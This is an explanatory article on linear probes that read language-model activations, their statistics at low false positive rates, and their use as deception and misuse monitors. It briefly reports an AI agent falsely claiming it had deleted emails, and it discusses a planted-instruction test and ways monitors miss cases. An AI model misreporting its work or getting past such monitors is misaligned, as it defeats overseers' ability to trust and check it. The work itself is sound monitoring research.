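# Linear probes for yes-or-no concepts inside language models, and how their accuracy translates into detection power

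## What is a linear probe, and how is one built?

A linear probe is a small classifier that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is true, hostile or deceptive. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers a language model computes while processing the text and compares that sum with a cut-off. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at each stage of its computation. They also use them as detectors, since a model's internals may contain information that its output doesn't reveal. Probes are now also used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyber-attack requests among the prompts users send to its Gemini models. Low running cost is much of their appeal, since the model computes its internal numbers anyway. Kramár and colleagues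 put the running cost of their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a second language model doing the same screening.

Lying is an example of a latent binary concept. It is binary because it has two values, z = 1 for a lie and z = 0 for an honest reply. It is latent because it may be present inside the model without showing in the text. For example, if a user asks a chatbot whether it is human and it answers yes, the answer is false, but it is a lie only if it contradicts what the model internally represents as true. The answer could instead be a mistake, and the text may not show which it is.

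### From text to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, one part of each layer (attention) brings in information from other tokens, and another part transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector, which is therefore a running total called the "residual stream". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of work on model internals, describes the residual stream as the channel through which all the parts of a transformer exchange information. The activation h is the value of this total for one token after one layer, so a reply of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 3,200 activations.

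A linear probe can work only if a flat boundary in this space can separate the activations of lies from those of honest replies, which is not guaranteed. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts as directions, and moving further along a direction means more of the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The success of linear probes on many concepts supports the weak version. Barez and colleagues also list concepts that a straight line describes badly, as evidence against the strong version.

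*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) sketches one way a direction for truth could arise. The team trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur next to true ones and false next to false. Distinguishing the two kinds of text helps the model predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later came to separate true from false linearly. This is a very simple setting, but the team found a matching pattern in pretrained models.

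### Building the probe

Building a linear probe starts with labelled texts. These are easy to produce for factual truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. Lies are harder to label because the label has to reflect what the model believes. In one test set used in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), a reply counts as deceptive if a harmful prompt leads the model to pick a multiple-choice answer that contradicts the belief it had shown before. However the labels are made, researchers then treat them as the truth and measure a probe's accuracy against them.

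Next the builder runs the model over all the texts and stores the activations at one layer. Training changes only the probe, not the model's weights. The builder chooses the layer by trying several. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted probes at ten depths in three models, using true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC (a measure of separation defined below, 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect) was 0.886 an eighth of the way up, 0.960 a little below the middle and 0.937 near the top. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the choice of layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.04 in any of the three models.

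Moustafa and colleagues found a less consistent effect of depth. Moving their logistic probe from 20% to 66% of the model's depth raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on replies where the model poses as something it is not, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on the multiple-choice lies. However, they tested on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, so their numbers mix the effect of depth with the effect of changing the kind of lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026, appendix), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, avoids choosing a single depth by fitting a separate linear probe at each of six depths.

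A reply has many tokens, so the builder has to pool them, meaning combine their activations or scores into one result for the whole reply. The common options are to use the last token's activation, average over all tokens, or score every token and keep the maximum. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores. If one token in 2,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.005 and the maximum is 10, which is why Kramár and colleagues prefer maxima for long prompts with a small harmful part. The drawback of using the maximum is that a longer text has more chances of a stray high score.

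On short texts, Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969 for truthfulness using the last token. Averaging over tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016, and taking the maximum lowered it by 0.051 to 0.101. For the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, averaging did slightly better than the last token, but by at most 0.015 and not significantly, perhaps because sentiment is spread throughout a review. The comparison puts the maximum at a slight disadvantage because they fitted the direction only on last tokens and then applied it to every token.

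Now the probe itself. It computes a score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where h is the pooled activation with its d numbers, w holds one weight for each, and b is a constant. Geometrically w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation reaches along it. All points with the same score form a flat sheet at right angles to w, and the boundary between "lie" and "honest" is one of these sheets.

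There are two usual ways to find w. The first is the difference of class means, which is the average activation of the lies minus the average activation of the honest replies, and needs no fitting. The second is logistic regression, which passes the score s through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to get a number between 0 and 1, and looks for the w and b that make these numbers match the labels. The penalty for one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), with y = +1 for a lie and y = −1 for an honest reply. A lie with a score of 3 gets a penalty of 0.05, and a lie with a score of −3 gets 3.05. The fit minimises the average penalty. This problem is convex, so a downhill search does not get stuck in a poor local solution.

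The last two steps are to choose a threshold and to test the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it. The threshold can be the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, a σ(s) of 0.5, or the value that best balances errors on a separate validation set. Kramár and colleagues used a validation set and gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Testing on new texts matters more than it does for most small classifiers, because a linear probe with 4,000 weights and 1,000 training texts can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. A perfect score on the training set therefore isn't evidence that the probe works. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. If the builder also compares results to choose the layer or the pooling, an unbiased estimate of accuracy requires a second held-out set.

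### Six replies, by hand

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Replies A, B and C are honest, and replies D, E and F are lies. A later reply, G, is the test.

| Reply | Label | h | w = (1, 0), threshold 3.5 | w = (1, −1), threshold 1.5 | w = (3, −2), threshold 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | honest | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | honest | (4, 3) | 4 (wrong) | 1 | 6 |
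| D | lie | (3, 0) | 3 (wrong) | 3 | 9 |
| E | lie | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| F | lie | (7, 3) | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| G | honest | (6, 5) | 6 (wrong) | 1 | 8 (wrong) |

The honest replies average (2, 2) and the lies average (5, 2). The difference is (3, 0), and since the length of w does not matter, we can use w = (1, 0). Each reply's score is then its first number, and the midpoint is 3.5. The probe classifies four of the six training replies correctly, but it wrongly flags C, which is honest, and misses D, which is a lie.

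The second number takes the values 0, 3 and 3 in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own, but it can help correct the errors because the two numbers rise and fall together within each class. If the second number tracks the length of the reply, and length also affects the first, then subtracting the second from the first removes that effect. The covariance-adjusted direction, which statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant, makes this correction with the formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and the matrix Σ records how the numbers vary within a class. Here Σ has rows (8/3, 2) and (2, 2), and the result is (4.5, −4.5), which points in the same direction as (1, −1). Using (1, −1), all six replies fall on the correct side of 1.5.

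Logistic regression also classifies all six training replies correctly, but with a slightly different line. When a flat boundary can separate the classes completely and no penalty keeps the weights small, logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest empty margin on both sides. For these replies, that boundary has w = (3, −2) and a threshold of 7.5. The two probes disagree on reply G, which was held out of training. The adjusted probe gives it a 1 and doesn't flag it, while the widest-margin probe gives it an 8 and flags it. A single held-out reply proves little, but it shows that held-out data can reveal differences between probes that the training data don't.

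*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can outperform the line between the class means when that line is not the direction that best separates the classes. Marks and Tegmark prove that the logistic and covariance-adjusted directions coincide given unlimited data and classes with the same spread. But with fewer texts than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to its diagonal. Increasing λ moves the direction from the fully adjusted one toward the plain difference of means. For truthfulness, the best reading direction was in between, with λ at about the average variance per dimension.

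The plain difference is still useful. It has no weights to overfit, and Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as logistic regression on datasets other than the training set in their two larger models, though less accurate in the smallest. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, uses it with the midpoint threshold from the example above to check whether the plain geometry of the activations contains a truth signal.

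### The basic measures

Now let a finished probe judge 1,000 fresh replies, 100 of them lies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate p is the share of lies in the population, 100/1,000 = 0.10. Sensitivity, α₁, is the share of lies that the probe flags, 80/100 = 0.80 (machine-learning papers often call it recall). Specificity, α₀, is the share of honest replies that the probe leaves unflagged, 810/900 = 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of honest replies that it flags, 1 − α₀ = 0.10. Sensitivity and specificity each use only one row of the table, so they do not change with the base rate as long as the kinds of lies and honest replies stay the same.

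A probe can reach a sensitivity (α₁) of 1 by flagging every reply, or a specificity (α₀) of 1 by flagging none. Probe quality, γ = α₁ + α₀ − 1, is 0 in both cases. It is also 0 for a probe that flags a random 30% of replies, which has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and the probe here has 0.70. In medicine, the same quantity is called Youden's J. The flag rate q, the share of all replies that the probe flags, follows from the other numbers: q = γp + (1 − α₀) = 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17.

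Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when the concept is rare. This probe gets 890 of 1,000 replies right, or 89%, but a probe that never flags anything would get 90%.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply. It does not depend on a threshold. Among the six training replies above, the difference-of-means probe ranks the lie higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but D against C), so its AUROC is 0.89, even though it misjudged two of the six replies. The table of 1,000 replies narrows the AUROC to a range. It gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a lie and an honest reply. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them, the lie is above the threshold and the honest reply is below it. In 20 × 90 = 1,800, the reverse is true. The order within each remaining pair depends on the exact scores,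 so the AUROC must lie between 0.72 and 0.98.

At a given threshold, a probe can perform much better or much worse than its AUROC suggests. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, the difference-of-means probe at the shallower of two depths had an AUROC of 0.62 on two of the test sets. With the same cut-off of 0.5, it caught 97% of the lies in one set and none in the other. Its ranking was equally mediocre on both, but the scores as a whole had shifted relative to the threshold. The AUROC is even less informative for a monitor that needs a very low false positive rate.

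### Where probes come from, and why they are linear

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to two 2015 studies in which researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The linear classifier probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to successive layers of trained image recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, since probes measure the model without influencing it. In ResNet-50, an image network, probe error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

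Deeper layers put information about the picture into a form that a simple classifier can use, and a linear probe measures how usable it is. A layer cannot add information about the picture and can only pass on or lose what it receives. Alain and Bengio use the example of a lion in the savannah to show why the form matters. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run.

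Later, around 2023, several groups trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark did so on the Llama 2 models with deliberately simple statements, reading the activation at the full stop. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified claims about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether such probes merely detect how probable a text is. Probes they trained on probability did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so the truth probes were not detecting probability alone, although other features correlated with truth could still have helped.

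Linear probes use a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier, such as a neural network, may work out the answer itself, though it would often be more accurate. For example, a large network given the activations of the first layer, which hold little more than the words, could learn to recognise false claims about cities by learning geography. We would then learn nothing about the model under study from its success. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this as the probe "learning the task", and adds that larger probes need more data.

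Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising alone. They gave each word a random label, the same one at every occurrence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In naming parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. In the harder task of finding which words depend on which grammatically, the neural networks were more accurate. The method suits properties of single words. Lying is a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov remarks that it is less clear how to apply the method to those.

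Not everyone prefers simple probes. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain about a property. That is right, but a linear probe is better for testing whether the model has already computed the property. People who only want to catch attackers don't need to settle this dispute, and the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini is not linear.

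### Readable information need not be used

A successful probe shows that someone can read the concept from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the steps above don't affect what the model does next.

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses can be large. Alain and Bengio put probes on a digit-recognition network before any training, when its weights were still random, and the error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers because random mixtures of pixels happen to be easier to classify than the pixels themselves. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model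 depended on it.

One can also add a probe's direction to the model's activations instead of erasing it. Marks and Tegmark did this with false statements and measured how far the model shifted toward treating them as true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as in a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with probes trained on the city statements, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two had very similar accuracy as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison across layers for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that changed behaviour best were closer to the difference of means than the directions that classified best were.

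For example, the best reading direction for the six replies was (1, −1), where the second weight serves only to cancel out reply length. Pushing an activation along (1, −1) would also change the number for length, which has nothing to do with lying.

Low accuracy is no easier to interpret than high accuracy. It may only mean that the concept is present in a form no linear probe can read. Barez and colleagues warn that even when erasing a property has no effect, this does not prove that the model ignores it, because there may be a second copy elsewhere. Most of these problems matter little for a lie detector, which has to distinguish lies from honest replies and can do so just as well with information the model never uses. Barez and colleagues accordingly accept probes for early detection and triage before further analysis, but consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's safety or alignment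 from probing results.

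## What does a probe's accuracy say about catching a single case?

Anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to choose one threshold, and it will be high if false alarms are a serious problem. The AUROC is a poor guide to how a probe performs at a high threshold, because most of the honest replies it counts score far below that threshold. To work out how many lies a high threshold catches, we need to assume something about how the scores are distributed, usually that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for both lies and honest replies.

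### From AUROC to sensitivity

Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for honest replies and s for lies. The separation s is then the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.645) = 0.95.

Now draw one lie and one honest reply at random. The difference between their scores is normal with mean s and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The lie scores higher whenever this difference is above zero, which gives

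AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

Solving for s gives s = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses this formula to simulate scores with a chosen AUROC.

At a threshold t, the sensitivity is Φ(s − t) and the specificity is Φ(t). Raising t slightly gains specificity in proportion to the height of the honest curve at t, and loses sensitivity in proportion to the height of the lie curve. Probe quality γ therefore peaks where the curves cross, at t = s/2, and

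best γ = 2Φ(s/2) − 1.

A monitor with a fixed false positive rate f can't choose the crossing point. Its threshold has to be z, the value that only a share f of honest scores exceed (the 1 − f quantile). The share of lies above it is

sensitivity = Φ(s − z).

For an AUROC of 0.95, s is 1.645 × 1.414 = 2.33 and the best γ is 0.755. Sensitivity and specificity are then both about 88%, so the probe flags 12% of honest replies. Reducing that to 1% requires a threshold of z = 2.33, which is also the average score of a lie, so the probe catches half of the lies. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is z = 3.09 and the probe catches 22% of lies.

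| AUROC | Separation s | Best γ | Lies caught at f = 5% | at f = 1% | at f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.448 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.635 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.755 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 0.854 | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.900 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

### A probe that does worse than the formula

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority or a cap on searches. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The team calls this falsification, meaning that the record of the agent's actions contradicts its claim. A language model labelled the transcripts. The team then fed them to another model,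 GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations, so the probe reads the internals of a model that is processing another agent's lie.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 Gemini trajectories (complete runs of a task) with falsification and 295 without. The formula then gives s = 2.88.

| False positive rate | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 79% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
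| 5% | 89% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The sample is small, but 7 out of 37 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 10% to 34%, so chance doesn't explain the gap at 1%.

The two rates also use different units. Zhang and colleagues count false positives per neutral turn, a single step of the agent's work, but count detections per trajectory, using the highest score of any token in it. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 15% of honest trajectories.

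The real share of honest trajectories above the 1% threshold must be much lower. An AUROC of 0.979 means that 2.1% of the pairs are in the wrong order. Each honest trajectory above the threshold forms a wrongly ordered pair with each of the 30 falsified ones below it, so at most 2.6% of honest trajectories (7 of 295) can be above it. Even with 2.6% in place of 1%, the formula predicts that the probe catches 82% of falsified trajectories, so the difference in units can't explain the shortfall.

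Even an accurate probe can miss single cases if the neutral scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than a bell curve allows. All 37 falsified trajectories scored above the level that 5% of neutral turns exceed, but 30 of them scored below the level that 1% exceed. Most of the falsified trajectories are therefore bunched between those two levels, and a few neutral turns score higher than they do.

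*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives a version of the formula for classes with unequal spread. If the standard deviation of honest scores is σ times that of lie scores, the sensitivity is Φ(μ − σz) and the AUROC is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations of the lie scores. With σ = 3 and the same AUROC, the formula predicts detection rates of 29%, 61% and 93%, much closer to the measured rates. This is only an illustration, because the mismatch in units remains.

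A small group of honest replies that resemble lies has a similar effect. Suppose a probe separates lies from ordinary honest replies by s = 4, which is excellent, but 2% of honest replies have the same distribution of scores as lies. The AUROC is still 0.988. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe flags half of these look-alikes, and therefore only half of the lies, whereas the equal-spread formula would predict 80% from this AUROC. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 5% of lies, while the formula would predict 54%.

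Look-alikes are common in practice. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe for cyber-attack requests. It flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts and, at the same threshold, 11.4% of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a well-known breach. How much that matters depends on whom the false alarms affect. When choosing thresholds, the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a look-alike.

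### One per cent of which honest replies?

The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a deception probe developed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues rebuilt it and matched the published results in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). The training data are pairs of exchanges. The user tells the model to be honest in one and deceptive in the other, and the model makes the same true statement in both, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Since the replies are identical, the probe can't rely on their wording. The probe is a logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

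On honest and deceptive replies in role-play scenarios, the rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. The formula would predict 58%. However, the false positive rate comes from 1,000 exchanges in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, rather than from the honest role-play replies. The probe can more easily separate deceptive role-play from these exchanges than from honest role-play, so the threshold can be lower, which lets the probe catch more deceptive replies.

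The difference can be large. Casademunt and colleagues also trained a probe of this type on Qwen3-VL-8B. On the role-play data it had an AUROC of 0.817 and caught 90.1% of deceptive replies at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. The two figures must rest on different honest replies, because a probe that catches 90.1% at a true 1% ranks at least 0.99 × 0.901 = 89% of pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply correctly, which means an AUROC of at least 0.89. With an AUROC of 0.817, the threshold must flag at least 9% of the honest role-play replies. The 1% is therefore relevant for monitoring ordinary chat but misleading for monitoring role-play.

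### Setting the threshold costs detections too

In practice, people have to use examples to estimate the score that 1% of honest replies exceed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how much this reduces detection. One of Gao's monitors combined a probe with a text classifier to recognise high-stakes requests. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of these requests when false alarms were limited to 5%, compared with the 78% that the formula predicts.

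The scores were better than that suggests. The monitor flagged only 0.66% of the harmless test inputs, and the formula predicts 48% detection at that rate. Detection was lower because the threshold was cautious. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the false positive rate would stay within the budget, and had 69 harmless inputs for setting the threshold. If 5% of harmless inputs really exceed a threshold, the chance that m of them all stay below it is 0.95^m, which is under 5% only when m is at least 59. With 69 inputs, the only threshold that met the requirement was the highest harmless score. By the same calculation, a 1% budget needs at least 299 harmless inputs, and a 0.1% budget needs about 3,000.

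In another of Gao's tests, an agent reads a document that contains a planted instruction, and a monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. But the agent made ten attempts at each task, and the 5% false-alarm budget applied to the whole task, which left a smaller budget for each attempt. Under that limit, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which at least one attempt went wrong.

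If each attempt sets off a false alarm with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of n does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 10, this is 40%. Keeping the rate for the whole task within 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and therefore a much higher threshold. Gao chose ten attempts per task as a stress test, and a system that runs each task once would lose less detection power. But the same problem arises with any monitor that keeps the maximum score over many tokens or turns.

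Detection at a low false positive rate depends on the upper tail of the scores, so the probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse detector. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals to focus on false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and came from test data Gao had already inspected, and a version aimed at a 5% rate did worse than the original probe.

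Many studies still report mainly the AUROC. Moustafa and colleagues chose it to measure how well the activations separate lies from honest replies, and they leave strict false positive limits to future work. Sensitivity at a single strict false positive rate is noisy. In the AgentDecept results at a 1% rate, each trajectory changes the sensitivity by 2.7 percentage points. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore plots the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and computes the area under the curve between 0.1% and 10%, which keeps the focus on low rates without relying on one threshold.

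### How many of the flags are right?

Judging how likely a single flag is to be right requires knowing the base rate. Suppose a good probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one input in 1,000 has the concept. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 have the concept, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8.3%, are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is α₁p/q, the rate of correct flags divided by the rate of all flags.

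With the same probe at the same threshold, 91% of flags are correct if the base rate is 10%, 48% if it is 1%, and 0.9% if it is 0.01%. Two people who apply it to data with different base rates can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to believe a flag.

The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that the concept is present by the likelihood ratio, α₁/(1 − α₀), which is 90 here. This raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:11, so the concept is still probably absent from a flagged reply. If the probe doesn't flag the reply, the chance that the concept is present falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

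For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% with the sensitivity still at 0.90. Under the normal model, this requires an AUROC of about 0.999. To estimate only how common the concept is, one can subtract the expected false alarms from the number of flags, but this doesn't identify which flags are right.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that harmless prompts dominate real traffic, so a safeguard that blocks whatever it flags may be unusable even at a modest false positive rate. If a flag only triggers a closer review, 1,089 inputs need review instead of 100,000, and they include 90 of the 100 real cases.

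### Adding a second check

The 1,089 flagged inputs can go through a second check that is slower and more expensive, with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it confirms 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 89% of the final flags are right. Sensitivity falls to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, because a case has to pass both stages.

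*Agentic Security* (2026) shows that likelihood ratios multiply when the stages err independently, and that a second stage adds nothing if it always repeats the first one's verdict. The benefit falls quickly as the second stage repeats the first more often. Suppose the second check repeats the probe's verdict on one flagged input in ten and judges the others independently. It then confirms about 109 false alarms instead of 10, and the share of final flags that are correct falls from 89% to 43%.

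A second check also allows the probe to use a lower threshold. According to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), false positives in the first stage only use extra computing time and don't affect users. If the probe with an AUROC of 0.95 flags 5% of harmless inputs, it catches 75 of the 100 real cases under the normal model. The second check then confirms about 68 of them, along with 50 false alarms. To produce only 50 false alarms on its own, the probe would need a false positive rate of 0.05%, and it would catch only 17 real cases. The second check can't recover the 25 cases the probe misses, because it only examines inputs the probe has flagged.

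Anthropic built a system of this kind to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to refuse. The team tested the system on production traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1%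 more computation.

The false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, because that figure includes all refusals, correct or not. The share of refusals that are correct is harder to estimate, since it depends on how often people really ask for such help. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt and the system caught them all, a fifth of the refusals would be correct.

The evidence on sensitivity comes from testers Anthropic paid to try to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This result measures how hard the system is to defeat, not the share of attacks it catches.

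Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe alone, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack attempts. It read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the probe did far better at that false positive rate than any row of the table above. One likely reason is that ordinary chat seldom resembles a request for weapons. On harmless scientific questions, the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers did.

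The probe also complemented the second stage well. On attack attempts, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone or pairing two classifiers.

Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement for Gemini, with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. Clear cases no longer need a second check, but the language model never reviews a false alarm with a very high score, so heavy tails remain a problem. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

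## How many inputs must be checked to detect a concept with an imperfect probe?

A probe that is often wrong about individual inputs can still measure how common a concept is, because its errors occur at predictable rates over many inputs. For example, a company might want to know what share of a week's replies are lies without needing to know which ones. The calculations below treat the probe's sensitivity and specificity as known, but in practice people have to estimate both from labelled examples, which adds uncertainty.

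### From flag rate to base rate

Correct flags make up a share α₁p of all replies, and false flags a share (1 − α₀)(1 − p). The flag rate is therefore

q = α₁p + (1 − α₀)(1 − p) = γp + (1 − α₀).

As a function of p, this is a straight line with slope γ. It starts at the false positive rate, when there are no lies, and reaches the sensitivity when every reply is a lie. Solving for p turns an observed flag rate q̂ into an estimate of the base rate:

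p̂ = (q̂ − (1 − α₀))/γ.

The probe that flagged 170 of 1,000 replies had a false positive rate of 0.10 and a γ of 0.70. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.10, the true share of lies.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medicine, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied it to a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, so about 3.1% of participants would test positive even if nobody had HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

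The correction fails if γ is 0, because the flag rate is then the same at every base rate. It can also estimate a negative base rate, which is impossible. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 1% of 1,000 inputs have the concept. The probe raises 58.5 flags on average, but about one time in nine it raises fewer than 50, which makes the estimate negative. A slightly negative estimate is usually due to chance. If the estimate is far below zero, the assumed error rates are probably wrong for this population, a problem Edwards and colleagues also point out.

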